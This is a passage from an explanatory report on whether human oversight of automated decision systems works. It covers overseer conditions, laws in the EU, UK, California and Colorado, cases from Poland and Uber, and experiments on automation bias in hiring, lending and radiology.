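The overseer must also want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues say her intentions must be fitting for her role: she must intend to reduce risks while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others. An unmotivated overseer fails this condition, and one with bad intentions can make matters worse. Their example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, and his many overrides could look like active oversight.

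Ordinary conflicts of interest are more common than malice. A manager who must prevent unfair hiring may also have to invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the system rates lower. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy.

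An assessor can't inspect intentions directly but can read the targets, the bonus rules and the forms. An officer who has to write a report each time she overrides the model, but not when she accepts its decision, may let the model's refusal stand because she fears her reasons will look weak. The assessor should also ask what happened to the last person who often overrode the model.

### Moral responsibility and its hard cases

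Sterz and colleagues draw on a common account of moral responsibility. In this account, a person is responsible for something if she can affect it, knows enough about her situation and controls what she does. These conditions correspond to causal power, epistemic access and self-control in their own definition, so they can shorten it to say that an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

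The shorter version follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it, but it affects who can fairly be blamed. A bank that allows ten seconds per file cannot fairly hold its officer responsible for the wrong refusals she confirms, because she had no chance to learn that they were wrong. Governments often want oversight so that some natural person will be accountable. By this reasoning, they can't make her accountable unless they also ensure she has the power, knowledge and working conditions that would make her oversight useful.

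The definition seems to give the wrong result when someone chooses not to know. Suppose the officer has an hour for each file and can open the payslips with one click, but never does. Taken literally, the definition means she is not responsible for a wrong refusal because she lacked sufficient knowledge, even though her ignorance is her own fault. The best repair is to count knowledge she could easily have obtained. She then has epistemic access and is responsible, but lacks the intention to look. This reading also helps the bank choose the right remedy, because the problem is her intention and putting more information on her screen would not help.

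The formula is harder to apply to a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. According to EDPS, US investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time and that Uber's system did not do enough to ensure her oversight. Under the formula, she had self-control and was responsible if she could have kept her eyes on the road, but not if supervising a car that nearly always drives itself would defeat any normal person's attention. Neither verdict seems right by itself. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and allow several people to share responsibility, which helps here because only Uber could have redesigned the job.

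The main weakness of the account is the word "sufficient". If an officer seems to meet every condition and still misses half of the wrong refusals, a defender of the account can always reply that her knowledge was not sufficient. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional because different settings call for different levels, and they leave open how much is enough in any given setting. The conditions are therefore useful for finding out why oversight fails, but they can't certify that it works, which the bank has to establish by measuring results.

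### Meaningful, effective, or automated in practice

Sterz and colleagues use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, but the EDPS distinguishes them. It defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines effective oversight as oversight that tangibly improves outcomes, particularly by preventing or mitigating harm and promoting fairness.

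The definitions overlap heavily because better decisions usually lead to better outcomes, but a better decision may not prevent harm if the human acts too late. The EDPS mentions systems that identify people for arrest and search, where police release some suspects after a human has assessed the case. The assessment improves the decision, but by then an innocent person has already been arrested. Similarly, a credit officer may be right to reverse the refusal of a car loan three weeks later, but by then somebody else has bought the car. An organisation that tracks only the quality of its final decisions will not notice this harm.

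For most organisations, the advice on recommendations matters more than the two definitions. EDPS considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the person making the final decision accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if the deployer believes that it makes no automated decisions. It cites the term "quasi-automation", from a 2019 work by Wagner, for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it operated alone and apply effective oversight to it.

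From 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. That does not prove that they deferred to it, because officers would also follow a good tool most of the time. The presumption avoids this argument because the deployer assumes that officers are deferring until it has evidence that they follow the tool because it is good. The EDPS offers the presumption as practical advice and says that it is not interpreting the law.

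### Job seekers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The profile determined how much support they received, and people in the third profile could use very few programmes. An adviser acted as the human supervisor and had the authority to change the profile.

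The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed only 0.58% of the algorithm's profiles, or about six in every thousand. If advisers had corrected every wrong profile and no others, the algorithm would have been right 99.42% of the time. A short questionnaire is very unlikely to predict a person's job prospects that well.

Conditions in the offices support a less flattering explanation. According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when or how to override the system. The system presented its results in a way that made them hard to check against a person's circumstances. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

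Sterz and colleagues' conditions separate these problems, which need different remedies. Where a manager prohibited overrides, the adviser had authority only on paper. Where a manager merely disapproved of them, she could still change the profile but had a reason not to want to. Poor training and unclear results limited her knowledge, and her workload left little time to make up for it. Training alone would therefore have achieved little where the manager did not allow overrides.

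Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the profiling scheme in 2018 because the rules on what data the offices collected should have been set by an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished profiling the following year. The scheme therefore ended because of a legal defect that had little to do with the advisers, who had supposedly supervised it for five years.

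### Token involvement in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and is based "solely" on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and authorisation by law. A literal reading of "solely" would leave the same gap as in the DIFC's law.

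The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines revised in February 2018. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, the oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

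This test covers causal power and most of epistemic access. It leaves out attention and incentives, so an exhausted officer with full authority and a complete file could pass it. Sterz and colleagues found a similar gap in the AI Act, which has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions because it focuses on actions.

The UK moved the test into statute with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what counts.

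The UK act also made the distinction between real and nominal oversight matter less. It generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender whose officers only click "confirm" is therefore not necessarily acting unlawfully, but it breaks the law if it withholds these safeguards on the pretence that a human decided.

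### Uber's deactivated drivers

Drivers in Britain and Portugal brought the best-known court test of token human involvement after Uber accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. Drivers can't work on the platform without an account, so deactivation is much like dismissal. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters, and argued that software had in effect dismissed them.

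Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity for a specialised risk team to investigate, and that at least two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. It concluded that the human involvement had been little more than a purely symbolic act, so the deactivations fell under Article 22 and the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown enough about what its employees did in these cases or what qualifications and knowledge they had.

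The courts heard about the same risk team but came to opposite conclusions, mainly because the district court accepted a description of the team's work, while the appeal court wanted evidence of it. A deployer who wants to rely on human review therefore needs records from the time of the decision. The case also gives reason not to rely too much on a second reviewer, since two people who look only at the software's fraud signal are very likely to agree.

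### California's duty to corroborate

California's governor signed SB 947, a law on automated decision systems at work, on 30 September 2026. It applies from 1 July 2027. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) prohibits an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer who relies on it "primarily" must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if the employer cannot corroborate it or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

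This goes beyond requiring human involvement, because it prescribes what the human does. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a picker for low productivity. The reviewer could look at the picker's supervisor evaluations, personnel file or work, or interview witnesses, and might learn that the picker's scanner had been broken for two weeks.

But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision from the same data that the software used. A reviewer who opened the scanner's records would find low productivity there too, and could honestly confirm the result. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. Those words are missing from the final text. Corroboration is also a slightly odd task for an overseer, since it invites her to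 look for support rather than mistakes.

The burden of proof is the law's strongest feature. Once an employee shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the review and notice duties. The employer must give the employee written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, with contact details for someone who can provide more information. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty, which won't deter a large employer, although courts can also award damages.

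SB 947 may do little for drivers like those who sued Uber. Amendments replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed "deactivation" from the decisions that require notice, according to the legislature's digest in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The duty to corroborate would then probably not cover app drivers whom the law treats as independent contractors.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado takes the opposite approach and assumes that a score influenced anyone who saw it. Its law on automated decision-making, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision". An output can meet that test if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision. The law has no general exception for cases where a human reviews every output (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026).

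The state's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The recruiter Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central one. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the result. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided:

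- independently reviewed substantial information other than the output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority to conduct her own review
- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' worked example about hiring, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at the AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has nothing to rebut it with.

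Of these legal tests, Colorado's comes closest to Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Authority gives the manager causal power, while information and expertise give her epistemic access. Time supports her knowledge and probably her attention. The test again omits intentions, so a manager with a strong incentive to follow the ranking could still satisfy it.

Evidence that a reviewer disagreed with the system needs careful interpretation. In an October draft, the presumption applied only if the decision matched the output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). In the text that Staney quotes, disagreement is instead one kind of evidence for rebutting the presumption. This is an improvement, because a manager can follow a score on some points and still reject the candidate. But it also gives employers a small incentive to produce a few harmless overrides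 for their records.

When an AI tool ranks applicants, human oversight may cover only those near the top. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) describes an employer that receives several hundred applications, ranks them with an AI tool and interviews mainly the people at the top. Good interviews provide real oversight of the choice among those candidates, but the tool has in effect rejected the people further down on its own.

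If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the tool falls under the law, but the employer has not broken the law or discriminated against anyone. The employer must tell people about the tool and explain adverse outcomes. People can then request a human review, which the employer must provide where commercially reasonable. Staney reports that AI may not assist in that review.

CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, objected to how much the law covers. In comments on the rules, it argued that Colorado's threshold was far lower than the one in California's privacy regulations, which apply to technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. It also argued that the ambiguity could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business. The law does create extra work, since an employer with careful managers now has to document their care. But a test of whether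 the technology replaced the human depends on the fact that is hardest to observe from outside, and an employer can prove it much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

No one knows yet how the rules will work in practice. They become final 20 days after publication, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by the company, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

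### A checklist for assessors

The conditions, the cases and the legal tests suggest seven checks, which an assessor could carry out in a few days at most organisations:

1. Follow several overrides to the end and see whether the outcome changed for the person affected, and whether it changed in time.
2. Ask the overseer to justify a recent decision from the evidence, with the system's output hidden.
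3. Time a careful review of one typical case, then multiply by the daily caseload and compare the result with the length of the working day.
4. Compare the overseer's work at the start and end of a shift.
5. Read the targets, the bonus rules and the paperwork that an override requires.
6. Find out which people the system filtered out before any human looked.
7. Ask for records made at the time of the decision that show what the overseer examined.

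The caseload calculation is the quickest check, and it can be enough to show that sign-off is nominal. An officer with 300 files to review in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If a careful review takes ten minutes, she can't be reviewing most of them carefully, even if the bank's procedures require it.

The override rate is the easiest figure for organisations to produce, but it can make oversight look better or worse than it is. Suppose an officer at each of three banks reviews 1,000 refusals made by a model and overrides 10. At the first bank, the model made 10 mistakes and the officer caught them all. At the second, it made 100 and the officer caught 10. At the third, the officer reversed 10 correct refusals and missed every mistake. All three banks report an override rate of 1%. Distinguishing between them requires knowing which refusals were wrong. A bank can, for example, place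 cases with known errors among the real ones and measure how many the officer detects.

An override rate close to zero is a reason to investigate, as it was in Poland, especially where the system predicts something uncertain. A high rate can mean an attentive officer, a bad model or a prejudiced overseer. A sudden rise just before an audit probably means that staff are overriding the system to create evidence of oversight.

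Time records are weak evidence too, because a reviewer may leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. Written reasons are better evidence, but only if they contain something the reviewer could not have copied from the system's explanation, such as a figure from the payslips.

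## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Researchers can measure how many of an AI system's errors people miss, because they can plant errors or choose cases whose true outcome they already know. Most of their experiments have given people no special help with finding the errors.

### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, in which 1,411 professionals in human resources (HR) and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Some worked without AI, some with a "fair" AI, and some with a "generic" AI that discriminated.

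The applicants were 528 members of the public in the two countries, whom the researchers recruited in February 2023 to do two tasks. The first task represented a job, and applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The second represented a loan. Each applicant received 100 units of experimental currency, worth €4.30, which an investment tripled, and then decided how much of the 300 units to send back. The researchers therefore knew how well each applicant had worked and how much each had repaid.

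They used these results to train a fair and a generic model for each task. All four were random forests, fairly simple models that combine the votes of many decision trees. The fair models used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score. The generic models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were right about 91% to 92% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, but both figures may be too high because the researchers did not check the models on a separate test set.

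The professionals made their choices between June and August 2023. HR staff earned money for each sum one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and bankers received the amount one of theirs had repaid. The average payment was €6.00 in HR and €4.40 in banking. This gave participants a financial reason to choose good performers, but not to choose fairly. The researchers also told everyone who used the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

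The warning did not make participants more cautious. They followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, and followed neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Instead, participants earned no more than the people who had no AI.

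Even this weak influence changed who succeeded. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but did not reduce the bias against Italians. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians, as the AI did.

Gaudeul and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers largely ignored the AI, while the Commission's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they followed fair and unfair advice equally. Both summaries are accurate, but the second finding matters more for oversight. A good overseer would have followed the fair AI and resisted the generic one. These participants did not distinguish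 between them, so their frequent overrides were not evidence of careful review.

Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants help explain this. They saw their role as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been correct.

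The experiment has limits. It took place online, participants earned a few euros, and the models were much simpler than the language models that many organisations now use, which can give fluent reasons for their advice. The researchers deliberately gave participants the same information about applicants as the models had, so participants had no other documents, such as payslips, to check. The main fault they could notice was the use of gender and nationality, and correcting it would often have cost them money. The results are therefore better evidence of whether people correct bias when nobody has made it their job than of whether a credit officer with a full file would spot a wrong refusal.

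In a University of Washington laboratory experiment on hiring, people's choices also reflected the AI's bias, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test for subconscious bias.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists have more expertise and better evidence than the participants in the hiring experiments, since they can look at the image themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

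| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study, reports on how radiologists handled wrong suggestions from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, resisted these suggestions about twice as often as the others, but still got more than half of those cases wrong.

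These figures probably overstate the harm. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done alone, and the correct suggestions may have raised their scores on the other cases. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead specialists, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

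In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same cases with a commercial AI product marking suspicious areas. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases. In those cases, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This difference seems too small to explain the whole fall, so readers may also have looked at cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

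By contrast, readers did better with AI on the 14 healthy cases it falsely flagged, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% without it. One possible reason is that readers can examine a marked area and rule it out, whereas a missing prompt gives them nothing to check. Readers did spend longer on cases with four or more prompts (34 seconds) than on cases with none (25 seconds), according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

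The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only ten readers and the AI was wrong in almost half the cases. But the same difference could matter in a bank. If the credit officer reviews only refusals, she may catch a wrong refusal, but no one reviews a wrong approval.

### Doctors and language models

Checking a language model's diagnosis is harder than checking a mark on an image, because the doctor may have to work through the whole case again. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, either with their usual reference sources alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while the physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

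In this trial, the doctors did not benefit from using GPT-4, even though it outperformed them. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trial is weak evidence of how accurate today's models are, but it may well still be hard to know when to accept a model's good advice.

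A second randomised trial in the review tested the effect of bad advice on 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. One group could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model. The other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases, and its members reasoned less accurately. Their training was not enough to protect them, which is a warning for any organisation that relies on a course to prepare its overseers. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

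Some of the problem may not be specific to AI. In another experiment covered by Sánchez, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A senior colleague's note on the file could therefore mislead the credit officer just as easily.

### When human and AI together beat the better of the two

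*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to having a human in the loop.

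They measured the benefit with Hedges' *g*, which puts results from different tasks on the same scale. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the calculation is:

*g* = (average score of human and AI together − average score of whichever did better alone) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A positive result means that the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone. The average was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average the combination did worse than the better of the two. If scores follow a normal distribution, the combination's average score would fall at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better one alone. However, the combination did clearly better than humans alone, with a *g* of 0.64. A bank could therefore truthfully report that AI had improved its officers' decisions, even if the model alone would have done better.

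Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Combining them also reduced performance when people chose from a fixed set of options, as a credit officer does, but not when they created something, such as a text or an image.

Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which people used the same interface for different tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, humans 55%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but humans were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, so they know which of its answers to ignore.

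Some of the average loss may come from the method. In a small experiment, the side that scores higher has often been a little lucky, so comparing the combination with that side sets the standard slightly too high. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average doesn't reliably predict the result at any particular bank.

More recent experiments with generative AI show the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find new studies, extract their results and combine them. By 26 October 2026, the agents had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. The agents could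 also have misread papers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the agreement with the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand, makes a large error less likely.

Neither analysis directly measures how well people catch errors. Oversight is meant to reduce harm, but average accuracy usually counts a trivial mistake and a disastrous one equally. A bank might reasonably accept slightly lower overall accuracy if its officers caught the few refusals that would do the most damage. But it would need evidence that they catch them, which an average accuracy score would not provide.

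### Reviewers who did catch errors

The best evidence that ordinary staff can notice a system's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline, where call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect needed further investigation. A technical fault caused the tool to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong.

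The workers also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation based on their experience and outside information, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Unlike the participants in most experiments, they were making real decisions about children, and nobody had planted the errors to test them. The study does not show that the workers caught every wrong score, and because the researchers observed the workplace as it was, they could not isolate why the workers did well.

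De-Arteaga and colleagues point to several advantages that the workers had:

- The correct information about a family's history was still in the data system, even when the tool had miscalculated it.
- They had time to look it up.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.
- They were free to contradict the score.

The first of these probably mattered a great deal. A worker who saw a low score beside a long record of previous reports had a concrete reason to doubt the score. The HR staff and bankers in the European experiment had no comparable evidence, because they saw only the information the model had used. The radiologists had the image, but choosing a BI-RADS category involves judgement, so a wrong suggestion could still look plausible. Reviewers seem to need evidence that clearly contradicts the system when it is wrong, and that they can check with much less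 effort than redoing the whole task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, cites research with a similar result, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone.

AI support has also worked well in a large trial of breast screening. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and their workload was 44% lower. If they had been missing many cancers because the AI did not flag them, more cancers should have appeared before the next screening. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, though the difference could be due to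 chance. A smaller study of 150 mammograms, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, also found that readers were more accurate overall with AI.

These results are compatible with the NHS readers' poor performance on cancers that the AI had missed. AI can make readers worse on the cases it gets wrong and still help them overall, if it makes few enough mistakes and catches enough of theirs. But the average improvement does not help patients whose cancers the AI misses, and a hospital that tracks only total detection will not notice if readers do worse on those cancers.

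Feedback may be another advantage. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, people did about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, a person and an AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), while without feedback they did worse (*g* = −0.17). The evidence is tentative, because neither figure clearly differs from zero and no study had varied feedback to test its effect. It fits the complaint from the HR staff and bankers that they never found out whether they had been right. It also suggests that short experiments may underestimate a loan officer who has spent years learning where a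 particular model goes wrong, if her bank tells her how the loans turned out.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, as many radiologists did with the wrong categories. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as the NHS readers did. In a 2010 review summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. An officer with many things to watch tends to look away from the part the machine seems to be handling well.

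People may also assume that the system knows better than they do, or overlook signs that it is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions both causes and describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes mixed evidence on whether time pressure increases the bias.

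Ordinary error is also easy to mistake for automation bias, because a doctor who agrees with a system's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where someone gave the right answer and then changed it after seeing the system's wrong one. By that standard, the 2023 mammography experiment can't show exactly how many errors the suggestions caused.

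#### Rare errors

Errors are harder to catch when a system rarely makes them. Suppose one refusal in 100 is wrong and an officer needs ten minutes to review each one carefully. She would spend nearly 17 hours on reviews for each error she could find. After a few days of confirming correct refusals, she has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too, and her attention is likely to drift.

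Cancer screening has the same problem. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), said that people reading screening images miss a larger share of cases as the disease becomes rarer. In a screening population where about 0.4% of people have the disease, removing half of the healthy people would raise that share only to about 0.8%.

The experiments could underestimate the share of AI errors that an overseer would miss, because they contain more errors than she would face at work. The suggestions in the 2023 mammography test were wrong in 30% of the main cases, and the AI was wrong in 47% of the cases that the NHS readers saw. People who see so many mistakes have more reason to become suspicious than an overseer who sees one a week.

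#### Advice that suits the reviewer

People may also accept advice more readily when it supports what they already think. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier research on this selective reliance, including a study of public officials who trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. An officer who distrusts self-employed applicants might accept a model's refusal of one without opening the payslips, but examine an approval closely. Her checks on approvals would look careful, and her prejudice would look objective because the refusals came from the model.

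The European experiment supports this idea less than its conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the discriminatory AI more often when it shared their preferences. But that would also happen if participants ignored the AI and chose the applicants they liked, since their choices would still match the AI's whenever they shared its preferences. The researchers found that personal preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as without one. People brought their own biases to the decision, but the AI did not seem to strengthen them.

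#### Loss of skill

An overseer who rarely does the task herself may become worse at it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. It covered 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after its introduction, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

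The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors, so a change in patients or season could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show that the loss lasts. AI can still be worth using, since in a separate trial with 685 patients it raised the detection rate during the examination from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the system fails or someone has to judge whether it is right. The UAE charter calls human judgement irreplaceable, but the Polish result suggests that employing credit officers may not be enough to preserve their judgement if they stop assessing loans themselves.

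#### Errors that no single case reveals

Reviewing one case at a time can hide poor accuracy as well as bias. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and received none for the patients the model missed.

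#### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, that designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, yet ask that person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. If the machine decides faster and considers more factors than the person, the person cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

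Bainbridge also argued that people are poor at watching for rare events and that their skills fade without practice. When the machine does fail, the situation is likely to be unusual, so the person needs more skill than before. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

The 2024 meta-analysis fits her argument, since people tended to make decisions worse when the AI was better than they were. The child-welfare workers show the argument's limit. They only had to notice that the model had the family's history wrong, which did not require predicting harm to children better than it did. Similarly, a credit officer may be unable to predict who will repay a loan better than a good model does, but can still see from a payslip that the model used the wrong income.

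## Deciding whether a human check can do the job and where to place it

People miss many of the errors they are supposed to catch, so an organisation should find out whether a human check can work before relying on one. Few policies require this. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents on public-sector algorithms, and concluded that requiring human oversight can make matters worse.

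### Green's objection

Of the 41 documents, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise a human's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green finds fault with each approach. An agency can get round a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person nominally sign off. Discretion can add new errors. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithms' advice to release defendants before trial, and judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. None of the documents defined meaningful input, and Green found little evidence that its usual components, such as explanations of the algorithm's output, help people catch mistakes.

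He also argues that oversight requirements make bad systems easier to adopt. An agency can praise an algorithm for outperforming its staff, then reply that the staff check it when critics point to its mistakes. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of the algorithm it used on job seekers, but called it a mere "second opinion" when the public raised concerns.

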